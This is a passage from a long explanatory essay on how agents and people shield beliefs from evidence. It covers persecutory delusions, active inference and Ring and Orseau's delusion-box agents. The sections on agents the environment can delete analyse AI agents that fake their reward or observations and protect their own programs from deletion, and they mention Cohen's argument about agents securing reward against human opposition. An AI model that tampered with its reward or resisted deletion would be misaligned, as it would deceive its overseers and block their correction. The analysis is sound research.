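Other tests measure resistance to evidence directly. In a typical one, people rate several explanations of a short scenario, then rate them again as further clues rule some out. Someone with a bias against disconfirming evidence keeps favoring an explanation that the clues have made implausible. Samson and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia and current delusions showed more of this bias than healthy people, but judged the evidence to be poor to moderate, partly because the samples were small.

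The evidence for "belief inflexibility" is better. Samson and colleagues found a medium-to-large association between inflexibility and how strongly people held their delusions, and rated the quality of the evidence as moderate to high. However, some of these studies measured inflexibility by asking patients whether they could be mistaken about the delusion. Someone who is certain of a belief will say no, so part of the association comes from the question itself.

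Treatment results raise a similar doubt. Metacognitive training teaches people to notice biases such as jumping to conclusions. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a review of meta-analyses, reports a moderate improvement (effect size 0.47) in symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. But in a meta-analysis that Samson and colleagues cite, the effect on the biases themselves was only 0.16, and was no longer significant when only randomized trials were included. The training may help for some reason other than reducing the biases.

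Corlett and colleagues have suggested that a delusion could grow stronger without new evidence. Recalling a memory makes it briefly changeable before the brain stores it again. If faulty error signals keep bringing a delusion to mind without contradicting it, the brain may store the belief more firmly each time. Lincoln and colleagues caution that researchers don't know when recalling a memory strengthens it and when it helps weaken it.

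A belief can also survive contrary evidence through ordinary reasoning. Suppose a passenger smiles at the woman. If she thinks attackers would pretend to be friendly, a smile is about as likely with a plot as without one, so it doesn't change how likely she thinks a plot is. Lincoln and colleagues mention recent Bayesian work on how people protect a core belief this way, by adding further beliefs around it. The added belief makes the smile uninformative to her, much as a hand on the bulb makes a thermometer reading uninformative, but it changes only her model. The smile is still good evidence that someone else on the bus could use.

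### Getting off the bus early

The behavior that looks most like rigging the evidence is how people with persecutory delusions deal with places that frighten them. They often avoid these places. When they do go, they may keep their distance from others, avoid eye contact or plan an escape. Psychologists call these safety behaviors. Freeman, Bradley and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions*, give an example of how someone might explain an uneventful journey: "The reason I wasn't attacked was because I quickly got off the bus".

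With this explanation, the journey doesn't count against the belief. Suppose the woman is 80% sure of the plot. She thinks that if it is real, she has a 50% chance of being attacked if she stays on for the whole journey, but only 5% if she gets off early. The table shows how sure she should be after several journeys without an attack.

| Journeys without an attack | Stays on the bus | Gets off early |
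|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 79% |
| 3 | 33% | 77% |
| 5 | 11% | 76% |

If she gets off early, an uneventful journey is almost equally likely whether or not there is a plot, so she learns almost nothing from it. If she stays at home, she learns nothing, and she makes no error of reasoning in either case.

An active-inference agent with her beliefs would get off early too. Suppose its preferences give a probability of 0.999 to having no attack. By its own estimate, the chance of an attack is 40% if it stays on and 4% if it gets off early. Its expected surprise, measured against its preferences, is then 2.76 nats for staying on and 0.28 for getting off. Staying on would provide about 13 times as much information, but the difference, 0.12 nats against 0.01, hardly affects the comparison. As with the rigged thermometer, the strong preference outweighs the information to be gained,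 and the agent would consider staying on only if it were close to indifferent about an attack.

Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, followed 64 people in daily life. For a week, participants received ten phone prompts a day to report their persecutory thoughts, mood and safety behaviors. When people reported more safety behaviors than usual, they tended to report more persecutory thoughts at the next prompt, about 80 minutes later on average. The reverse was also true, which suggests a vicious circle. The effects were small, with standardized coefficients of 0.13 and 0.16, and people missed a third of the prompts. The order of events fits the idea that safety behaviors sustain the belief, but something else, such as a stressful afternoon, could have increased both.

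Avoidance can't be the whole explanation. Lincoln and colleagues point out that some people with delusions don't withdraw, and that grandiose delusions often involve no fear. Some people also collect evidence for the belief. The woman might scan the bus for hostile faces and remember only the ones she finds. Her suspicion may even put people off and lead them to treat her badly. That hostility would be real, so this wouldn't be tampering, but it would be self-evidencing in Hohwy's sense, because the belief would have helped produce the observations that support it.

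### What happens when people test the belief

If safety behaviors keep a delusion going, dropping them should weaken it. Freeman and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 30 patients, who spent about half an hour in virtual trains and lifts with computer-generated people. The researchers encouraged half the patients to drop their safety behaviors, for example by walking up to the virtual people and staring at them. They told the rest to use whatever safety behaviors helped them stay. Average conviction in the delusion fell from 79.8% to 46.5% among those encouraged to drop the behaviors, and from 78.5% to 67.6% among the rest.

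The difference is large for one afternoon, and both groups had faced the same virtual crowds. But everyone knew which instructions each patient had received, and only the first group was told that they had to drop their defenses to learn they were safe. So some patients may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Two larger trials with masked assessors found smaller differences. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, compared six months of therapy with six months of friendly conversation with the same psychologists. Most patients in the therapy group worked on dropping their defenses and on problems such as worry and poor sleep. Freeman, Lister and colleagues (2023), in *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy*, compared four sessions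 of belief-testing in a virtual shopping center with four sessions of relaxation in virtual beach and forest settings.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Extra fall in conviction, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day experiment, 2016 | 30 | same scenes, keeping defenses | 22.0 (3.2 to 40.9) |
| Feeling Safe, 2021 | 130 | befriending | 10.7 (1.6 to 19.8) |
| Virtual shopping center, 2023 | 80 | relaxation | 2.2 (−8.4 to 12.8) |

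The 2023 result is disappointing for the treatment but is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Belief-testing did not reduce safety behaviors any more than relaxation did, so the trial couldn't show what happens when people give them up. The 2021 trial has the same problem, since safety behaviors fell nearly as much with befriending as with therapy. Changes in safety behaviors accounted for only 11.2% of the therapy's effect on conviction, compared with 0.6% for changes in jumping to conclusions and 94.1% for changes in how far patients thought they might be mistaken. That last measure, however, is close to a measure of conviction itself. The 2023 paper also cites a Dutch trial with 116 patients in which reduced safety behaviors did explain the benefit of a longer virtual-reality therapy.

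*Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions* later grouped patients from the 2021 trial by how they had changed. In one group of 14, average conviction was 98.1% before the therapy and 90.9% after it. Starting with such high conviction helps explain why it fell so little. If each full bus journey without an attack halves the odds of a plot, someone who is 80% sure of the plot reaches even odds after two journeys, but someone who is 98% sure needs about six. Starting conviction can't be the only reason, because average conviction in nine other patients fell from 91.3% to 17.2%.

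The 2016 experiment gives reasonable support to the idea that safety behaviors protect delusional beliefs, and the later trials neither confirm nor rule out this idea.

### Why believe something so unpleasant?

Persecutory delusions are distressing, and people can lose their jobs and relationships because of them. It seems odd that a brain that minimizes surprise would settle on such a belief.

Part of the answer is that low surprise needn't be pleasant. Suppose a glance has a probability of 0.05 if the passengers are harmless and 0.5 if they are planning an attack. Believing in the plot then reduces the surprise of each glance from 3.0 to 0.69. The woman would still much prefer to be safe, but an active-inference agent's preferences affect which actions it chooses, not which explanation best fits what it has seen. This accounts for the distress reasonably well but is less successful with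 uncertainty, since someone who expects an attack may wonder all day when it will come.

*Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarizes a further reply from Corlett, who argues that faulty error signals disrupt automatic learning and that adopting the delusion allows learning to resume. The delusion would then be better than the confusion that came before it, even if it is much worse than being well. Some patients do describe a period in which the world seems strange and full of odd coincidences. But the reply is hard to test, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with the faulty signals and no delusion. Lincoln and colleagues describe many proposals that a delusion brings relief or a sense of control, but very few direct tests of them.

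### Does a delusion need a second fault?

Two-factor theorists, such as the psychologist Max Coltheart, argue that strange experiences are not enough to cause a delusion. Their standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to them. On their account, brain damage cuts face recognition off from the usual emotional response, so a familiar face feels wrong. But *The Generative Adversarial Brain* notes that some people have this abnormal experience without the delusion. Something else must therefore go wrong in those who become deluded. Coltheart and colleagues think it is a failure to evaluate beliefs, caused by damage to the right frontal part of the brain.

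This is a serious argument, since a theory that mentions only odd signals can't explain why two people with the same signals end up with different beliefs. But the proposed second fault also has problems. The psychologist Ryan McKay objects that if patients can't take in evidence, it is strange that they take in the abnormal experience and only then stop. He suggests instead that they care too much about explaining what they experience and too little about how plausible the explanation was beforehand. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* points out that people with faulty belief evaluation should also believe visual illusions, which doesn't seem to happen. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that none of the candidates for the second fault, whether a bias, a deficit or an occasional lapse, shows that belief formation is itself pathological.

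Predictive-processing theorists reply that the two-factor view separates perception from belief too sharply. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* explains that, on their theory, both belong to one process of inference, with perception at its faster, more concrete levels and belief at its slower, more abstract ones. People with the same odd experience could then differ in how much weight they give to higher-level beliefs. But *A cognitive account of belief* observes that the predictive-processing account still uses one mechanism to explain how a delusion forms and another to explain how it lasts. The two views may therefore differ less than their names suggest.

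Lincoln and colleagues raise a harder problem for predictive processing. People with Capgras delusion sometimes realize for a moment that the belief is false. If high-level beliefs shape perception, the face should then start to look right and the delusion should fade, but it doesn't. But they also doubt that a delusion needs a marked deficit to survive, given how often healthy people hold on to their beliefs. The woman on the bus, for example, could stay convinced for years just by getting off early.

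### The passenger and the delusion box

Getting off early affects the woman's evidence much as a delusion box would. Whether anyone attacks her normally depends on whether the passengers are dangerous, and leaving removes most of that dependence. Leaving probably counts as interference with observation by Emmons and colleagues' standard, because if there were no plot, she could stay on the bus just as safely and learn more.

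Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent knows that its input is fake because it wrote the program. The woman doesn't know that her journeys are almost no evidence either way, and thinks they show how narrowly she keeps escaping. If she knew how little they showed, she would have some reason to stay on the bus and find out.

She chooses to leave because she doesn't want anyone to hurt her, not to protect her belief, whereas the agent uses the box because of how it changes the agent's observations. Leaving would be sensible if the plot were real, and she wouldn't think of it as a way of managing evidence. She doesn't have to be certain of the plot, either. If an attack would be 100 times as bad as a long walk home, getting off early is worthwhile whenever she thinks it has more than a 1% chance of preventing one, so she could come to doubt the plot quite seriously and still never test it.

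Unlike a person with a delusion, the agent also achieves its goal, a perfect score. Schönig and colleagues found that safety behaviors predicted worse mood and more persecutory thoughts at the next survey prompt. They didn't rule out a few minutes of relief between prompts, which might be enough to keep the habit going.

Grandiose delusions may resemble an agent's self-tampering more closely than other delusions do. Someone who believes they have a special mission gains a sense of importance from the belief, much as an agent that scores plans by what it will later believe gains from rewriting its own model. Some motivational theories in Lincoln and colleagues' review hold that people keep delusions because the delusions satisfy such needs. But the person would have to benefit from the belief without recognizing that as the reason for holding it, whereas the agent can know what it has done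 without losing the benefit.

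## Whether the need to survive prevents tampering

The woman who gets off the bus early can avoid evidence for years because doing so doesn't deprive her body of anything it needs. But an animal that faked the feeling of having eaten would stop looking for food and soon starve, and then it would have no observations at all. This is probably the strongest defense of surprise-minimizing agents. An animal can gather evidence for its own existence only while it is alive, so it has to actually eat to keep gathering that evidence.

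Natural selection would almost certainly eliminate, before long, any kind of animal that regularly starved before breeding because it faked its own fullness. But this doesn't show that a living animal would refuse a way of faking fullness that its ancestors never encountered. To refuse it, the animal would have to foresee the harm and be minimizing a score that counts it, which surprise doesn't automatically do.

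Suppose an animal's preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to feeling full. Foraging makes it feel full on 90% of days. A device could make it feel full every day, but the animal would then stop eating and die after 10 days. The average surprise under its preferences is 0.346 a day for foraging and 0.051 for faking, the same figures as for the fire and the rigged thermometer. Over 100 days, foraging adds up to 34.6, while faking adds up to only 0.5 because surprise stops accumulating when the animal dies. An early death is therefore an advantage if behavior is judged by total surprise. Berseth and colleagues' agents exploited much the same loophole when they lost at Tetris quickly.

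The loophole closes only if the animal's preferences give a very low probability to being dead and its score keeps counting surprise after death. If that probability is 0.001, each day of being dead adds 6.9 to the total surprise, and the 90 days after the animal starves add 622. Foraging is then much better for an animal that plans at least 11 days ahead, but one that plans less far ahead still uses the device.

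The animal could also forage every day and use the device to fake being full whenever it came home hungry. This would keep it alive, with a surprise of 0.051 a day. The need to survive gives it a reason to eat, but gives it a reason not to tamper with its hunger only if it uses hunger to decide when or how much to eat.

### Agents that the environment can delete

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that their agents are immortal. Each agent's program is stored in the environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. At each step the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. An agent counts as dead when the environment replaces its program with one that no longer pursues the agent's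 aim.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which scores 1 on each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. It benefits from learning about its surroundings because this helps it avoid danger, but only as far as it can learn safely.

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action is harmless, and another makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this kind of world probable enough, it never takes the dangerous action again. If that action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent wouldn't find out, so it may miss information that it needs to survive.

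Ring and Orseau find it intuitively clear that a survival agent would not let the delusion box interfere with its observations, because the box can't give it any information about threats to its program. They allow one exception, a world that rewrites any agent that doesn't use the box.

The reward-seeking agent behaves differently. According to Statement 6, the best possible version of it, which knows its environment fully, is equivalent to the best possible survival agent. This holds under two special conditions:

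1. The environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton", which always makes the same move and sets the box to output 0.
2. Each observation has room for everything the world sends, including the true reward, alongside the reward that the box supplies.

While its program is intact, the agent sets its reward to 1 on every step. If the environment replaces that program with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The survival agent also scores 1 exactly when its original program is running, so both agents have the same reasons to avoid danger, even though only the first has any use for a faked reward.

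This is close to the opposite of what the defense from survival predicts. The threat of deletion makes the agent both fake its reward and guard its program, and faking gives it more reward to protect. If the environment deletes the agent 100 steps early, an agent that averages 0.6 per step without faking loses 60 points, while one that fakes a reward of 1 loses 100. Cohen reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, about agents that secure their reward against human opposition.

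The first condition matters because if the simpleton left the box's output at 1, the reward would stay at 1 after the agent's program was gone, and the agent would have no reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau believe the equivalence has a more general meaning, and that agents that have to learn about their environment should come to behave the same way. That seems reasonable for agents whose faked reward stops when they do, but they argue for it only in the special case.

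### The prediction agent's dilemma

The second condition lets the reward-seeking agent watch for danger while it fakes its reward. The prediction-seeking agent can't easily watch for danger while it uses the box, because using the box blinds it.

Ring and Orseau again consider a special case, in which the simpleton that might replace this agent leaves the world's observations unaltered. In a complex world, those observations would lead to many wrong predictions, so the agent has reason to keep its program. To keep it, the agent needs to know what is happening around it, but finding out means making prediction errors. They call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and suspect that it would still find the box "quite appealing".

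How the agent resolves the dilemma should depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the environment deletes a blind agent with a probability of 1% per step and a watchful one with a probability of 0.1%. A watchful agent predicts 80% of its observations correctly, a blind one predicts them all, and a deleted one scores 0. The expected totals are:

| Steps the agent plans for | Prediction agent, blind | Prediction agent, watchful | Reward agent, faking and watchful |
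|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 76 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 506 | 632 |

The need to survive protects the prediction agent's observations only if the agent plans more than 52 steps ahead. If it plans for 52 steps or fewer, it does better blind than watchful. The reward agent always does best by faking its reward and staying watchful.

The dilemma may be less severe than Ring and Orseau suggest. The box receives the world's observations before it replaces them, so the agent could program it to show zeros unless something dangerous appeared. If warnings came once in 100 steps, they would cause at most one wrong prediction in 100. The agent would be safe from any threat it had programmed the box to detect, but it would observe nothing else about the world. This works only if the agent already knows how to recognize danger, which it would have had to learn from unaltered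 observations.

The goal-seeking agent also generally blinds itself when it uses the box, so it faces a similar conflict. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe place first and then use the box, or to pursue its goal honestly. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous, the need to survive could lead it to use the box instead.

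Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't reduce to a survival agent. They argue this for a simpler version that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0, so the agent has to stay intact to be surprised, but staying intact doesn't guarantee surprise. The agent protects its program so that it can keep learning. The threat of deletion makes it more timid but gives it no reason to deceive itself.

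None of these agents eats, and their deletion comes from outside. Using the box can lead to deletion only by hiding a threat. If using the box reliably led to deletion, a reward-seeking agent that knew this and planned far enough ahead would not use it. Ring and Orseau don't examine this case, which would be closer to that of the starving animal.

### A scientist who is sure of being alive

On a view that goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, the brain is like a scientist who tests hypotheses about the causes of its sensations. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that if the brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist". They say it is committed in advance to the theory that it is alive, gives rival theories no fair chance, and manipulates the experiment until it gets the result it wants. They add that only this sort of scientist could survive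 in a changeable world.

In one of their examples, someone trips on the stairs and could predict the fall quite accurately, including the broken neck. An impartial scientist would be satisfied with that prediction. But the brain has to treat the fall as very improbable, however well the evidence supports it, and do all it can to get the person upright again.

In this example, the bias towards "I am alive" leads the person to act on the world by grabbing the banister, and they really do stop falling. But a crooked scientist can also make up data, and the bias doesn't by itself favor grabbing the banister over creating a false sense of balance. Either would supply evidence for "I am alive" in the short run.

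Bruineberg and colleagues would have to answer from their measure of surprise, which compares the body's actual condition with the conditions it needs. Suppose healthy body temperatures follow a bell curve around 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A temperature of 39.8°C then has a surprise of 15.9. If something interfered with the person's sense of temperature so that it registered 37°C, the surprise of that signal would be only 0.2, but the surprise of the body's actual temperature would still be 15.9, so the false signal would not reduce surprise by their measure.

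The person can't apply this standard because, as Bruineberg and colleagues say, an organism can't evaluate this kind of surprise directly and has to rely on free energy instead. They argue that lowering free energy will also keep the body within safe limits. This doesn't follow when the signal is faked, because the organism can compute a low value while its body overheats. They show why an organism that faked its signals would die, but not whether it would see any reason to stop.

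### What a demon has to do

Hohwy considers a more extreme kind of fakery in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017). The demon comes from Descartes, who imagined a being that controls everything a person senses. Hohwy accepts that a brain that minimizes prediction error could never rule out such a demon, because all its evidence arrives through its senses. But he argues that action limits what the demon can do.

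Suppose the agent predicts the feeling of raising its arm. To keep the agent's prediction errors low, the demon has to detect this prediction and supply the matching sensations. If the agent then waves to a friend, the demon has to supply a friend who responds. If the demon refuses, the errors grow. The agent first revises its model, but it will eventually perish if the errors continue. A demon that wants to keep its victim therefore has to adapt to what the victim does. Hohwy compares the pair to two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam, which the physicist Christiaan Huygens observed in the seventeenth century. Each clock nudges the beam, and they gradually come to swing together.

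So the agent is right about some things even in the demon's world. It may be wrong about what an arm is made of, but it is right that something out there rises when it tries to raise its arm, tires under a heavy load and catches the attention of friends. Hohwy thinks a purely passive observer would be less protected from false models, because it could only keep changing its model to fit whatever input arrived.

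If this argument covered tampering, it would be a strong defense, because it would mean that nobody could keep an agent's predictions accurate for long without a world that responds to its actions. But Hohwy sets aside three cases, and one of them is a direct causal link from an agent's actions to its sensations. That is what a delusion box provides. An agent with a box doesn't need the demon to follow its lead, because it writes the sensations itself. (The other two cases are a demon that happens to guess every prediction, and one that can calculate the future perfectly from the laws of nature.)

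The philosophers Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, whom Hohwy discusses, argue that anyone who wanted to keep a brain alive in a vat would have to give it a body, or something that served the same function. This is plausible, but a vat that fed the brain properly could still give it false sensations about everything else. An agent needs real nutrients to stay alive, but it needs true sensations only if it has to find the nutrients itself.

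In his 2026 book, Hohwy defends a more moderate view of self-evidencing. He admits that it looks circular and serves the agent's own interests, but argues in one chapter that it can still produce accurate representations. On his account, self-evidencing agents are neither always right nor always wrong. This fits the cases above well. A self-serving agent that has to find its own water will tend to have accurate beliefs about where water is, because false ones would leave it thirsty. It has much less need for accuracy about things that don't affect its survival.

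Hohwy also treats self-evidencing as a consequence of existing, rather than an ability that some organisms have evolved. If so, it can't distinguish agents that fake their sensory evidence from agents that don't, because an agent that faked its evidence would also count as self-evidencing for as long as it existed.

### Does the free energy principle describe a need to survive?

The argument that the need to survive prevents tampering assumes that the free energy principle correctly describes what it is for a living thing to need food. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the principle's central claim is inadequate. This claim is that an organism survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Nave made much of this case in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022).

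Britain's electricity control center keeps the voltage across the national grid steady at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand, releases water from reservoirs to generate extra power, and runs on electricity from the grid it controls. If it failed badly enough, it would lose power once its backup generators ran out. In free-energy terms it looks much like an organism, because it acts to maintain a preferred condition that its own activity depends on.

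Nave argues that the resemblance is superficial. If the power fails, the center's wires and transistors stay as they were, and it can start again when the power returns. A cell can't restart this way because its enzymes and membrane are unstable, and it has to keep rebuilding them with energy that it can obtain only because they are working. If the supply stops for long enough, the cell falls apart for good. A theory that describes the center, the cell and even a pendulum as staying in their most probable states leaves out this difference.

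If the control center's software in her example rigged its own voltmeters to read 400 kilovolts, the result might be a blackout, some angry customers and a restart. A cell that did something equivalent could not be restarted. This severe and irreversible penalty comes from the cell's metabolism rather than from surprise minimization, so a defender of surprise minimization can rely on it only when the agent is alive. The argument doesn't help with agents whose parts survive being switched off.

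In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave says that organisms do have to keep some things stable and that active inference is a handy way to describe how they do it, but not the foundation of cognition. She also thinks a living system should aim to tolerate as much variability as it can, because that prepares it for new situations. Such an organism would have less to gain from faking a steady signal than one that tried to hold everything constant.

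Hohwy and Nave still disagree strongly. The announcement of a joint symposium on their books (ISPSM, 2026) presents them as opposite answers to whether the free energy principle can explain what sort of beings we are. But neither view shows that the need to survive prevents tampering. Even if everything an organism does is directed at its own continued existence, as Nave believes, it has to pursue that end through signals, and it may follow a signal that no longer tracks its survival.

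### Rats that work for a current

Rats have done this in the laboratory. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive an electric current in their own brains. *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark experiments from SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking, describes how the work began. Olds put a rat on a table top and used a switch to send current through an electrode in its brain. When he did this each time the rat was in one corner, it kept coming back to that corner. When he changed the place, the rat's preference changed too.

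To convince other learning researchers, Olds and Milner switched to a Skinner box, in which a rat could press a bar to turn on the current. They tested 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region of the forebrain, spent 75% to 92% of the time pressing the bar while it delivered current, and 6% to 21% after it stopped. At several other sites, the current had little or no such effect.

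That box contained no food, so the experiment couldn't show whether rats would give up eating. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats one bar that delivered food and another that delivered stimulation to the septal area or the hypothalamus. The rats could get food for only an hour a day, and some spent so much of that hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive.

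This experiment is the most direct evidence against the idea that the need to survive stops animals from preferring an empty signal to a real good. Hunger is about as basic a need as an animal has, and the food was within reach. But the design sharpened the conflict by limiting food to one hour a day. With food available all day, a rat could have pressed for current and still eaten, like the imaginary animal that forages and also uses its device, and the habit might not have killed it.

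It also isn't clear that the current imitated any sensation of food. The rats' stomachs were still empty, and presumably their bodies kept registering hunger. If they had been minimizing surprise relative to an expectation of being fed, they should have pressed the food bar. The current may have imitated a more general signal that things were going well, or it may have just strengthened whatever the rat had just done, as Turner says reward does in machines. Either way, the rats are better evidence about wireheading than about surprise minimization.

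Self-stimulation was also a problem for an older theory related to surprise minimization. Many psychologists of the time held that animals learn whatever reduces a drive, such as hunger or pain. On that view, animals should try to escape a strong input to the brain, but these rats worked to get it. An early survey with 76 electrodes, placed roughly at random, suggested that the effect wasn't confined to one spot and that stimulation was rewarding over a far larger area than it was punishing.

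Nothing in a rat's life or ancestry links pressing a bar for current to starving a week later. A rat can learn within seconds that the bar delivers current. Learning that pressing it is harmful would take several days of growing weakness, and the rat would still have to connect the weakness to the bar.

### Addiction

People with addictions often know the harm involved, which makes addiction a harder test for the defense. Active-inference theorists have explained addiction in two main ways. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argued in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (2015) that a person with an addiction may be reasoning correctly from a poor model. They used a task in which someone can accept a small offer now or wait for a larger one that may never come. An agent whose prior beliefs make waiting look hopeless will take the small offer every time, which is the correct choice given those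 beliefs.

In *Embodying addiction* (2020), Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld, two of whom also worked on the crooked-scientist paper, propose that a drug gives the person a false signal that they are well adjusted to their surroundings, when they are in fact becoming less so. The person then gets better at living as a user of the drug and neglects other needs.

Their account comes close to describing evidence tampering. The signal normally tracks how well someone is coping, and the drug changes the signal without improving the coping. It also suggests that the need to survive offers so little protection because the drug affects the signal that would otherwise prompt the person to change course. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' account fits better when someone understands the danger but gives the distant future little weight. If each day counts half as much as the one before, a harm 10 days away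 counts for about a thousandth of the same harm today.

Both explanations are plausible, but both are flexible enough to fit many different choices after the fact. Most people with addictions also keep eating, and many live for decades. In that respect they resemble Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent more than Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, since the agent fakes one signal but attends to the others well enough to stay alive.

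### When survival protects

A diver who rigged an air gauge to always read "full" could be dead within the hour, and any trained diver knows that. The harm would come soon, the diver's model predicts it, and the false reading would hide what the diver most needs to know. Under these conditions, even a surprise-minimizing agent should want accurate readings, as long as it counts its own death as a very bad outcome.

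The protection weakens when one of these conditions fails. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats faced a harm days away that they could not predict. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can predict danger, but faking its reward doesn't hide any information it needs. A diver with a second, accurate gauge could rig the first and be no worse off, but would gain nothing unless the diver cared about the reading for its own sake.

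At 10°C, the person in the cold room is uncomfortable, but the cold won't kill a healthy adult that afternoon, and they can feel it on their skin whatever the thermometer reads. The need to survive gives them a good reason to put on a coat and, if the temperature keeps falling, to light the fire. It gives them very little reason to take their hand off the thermometer's bulb, unless holding it stops them from doing these things.
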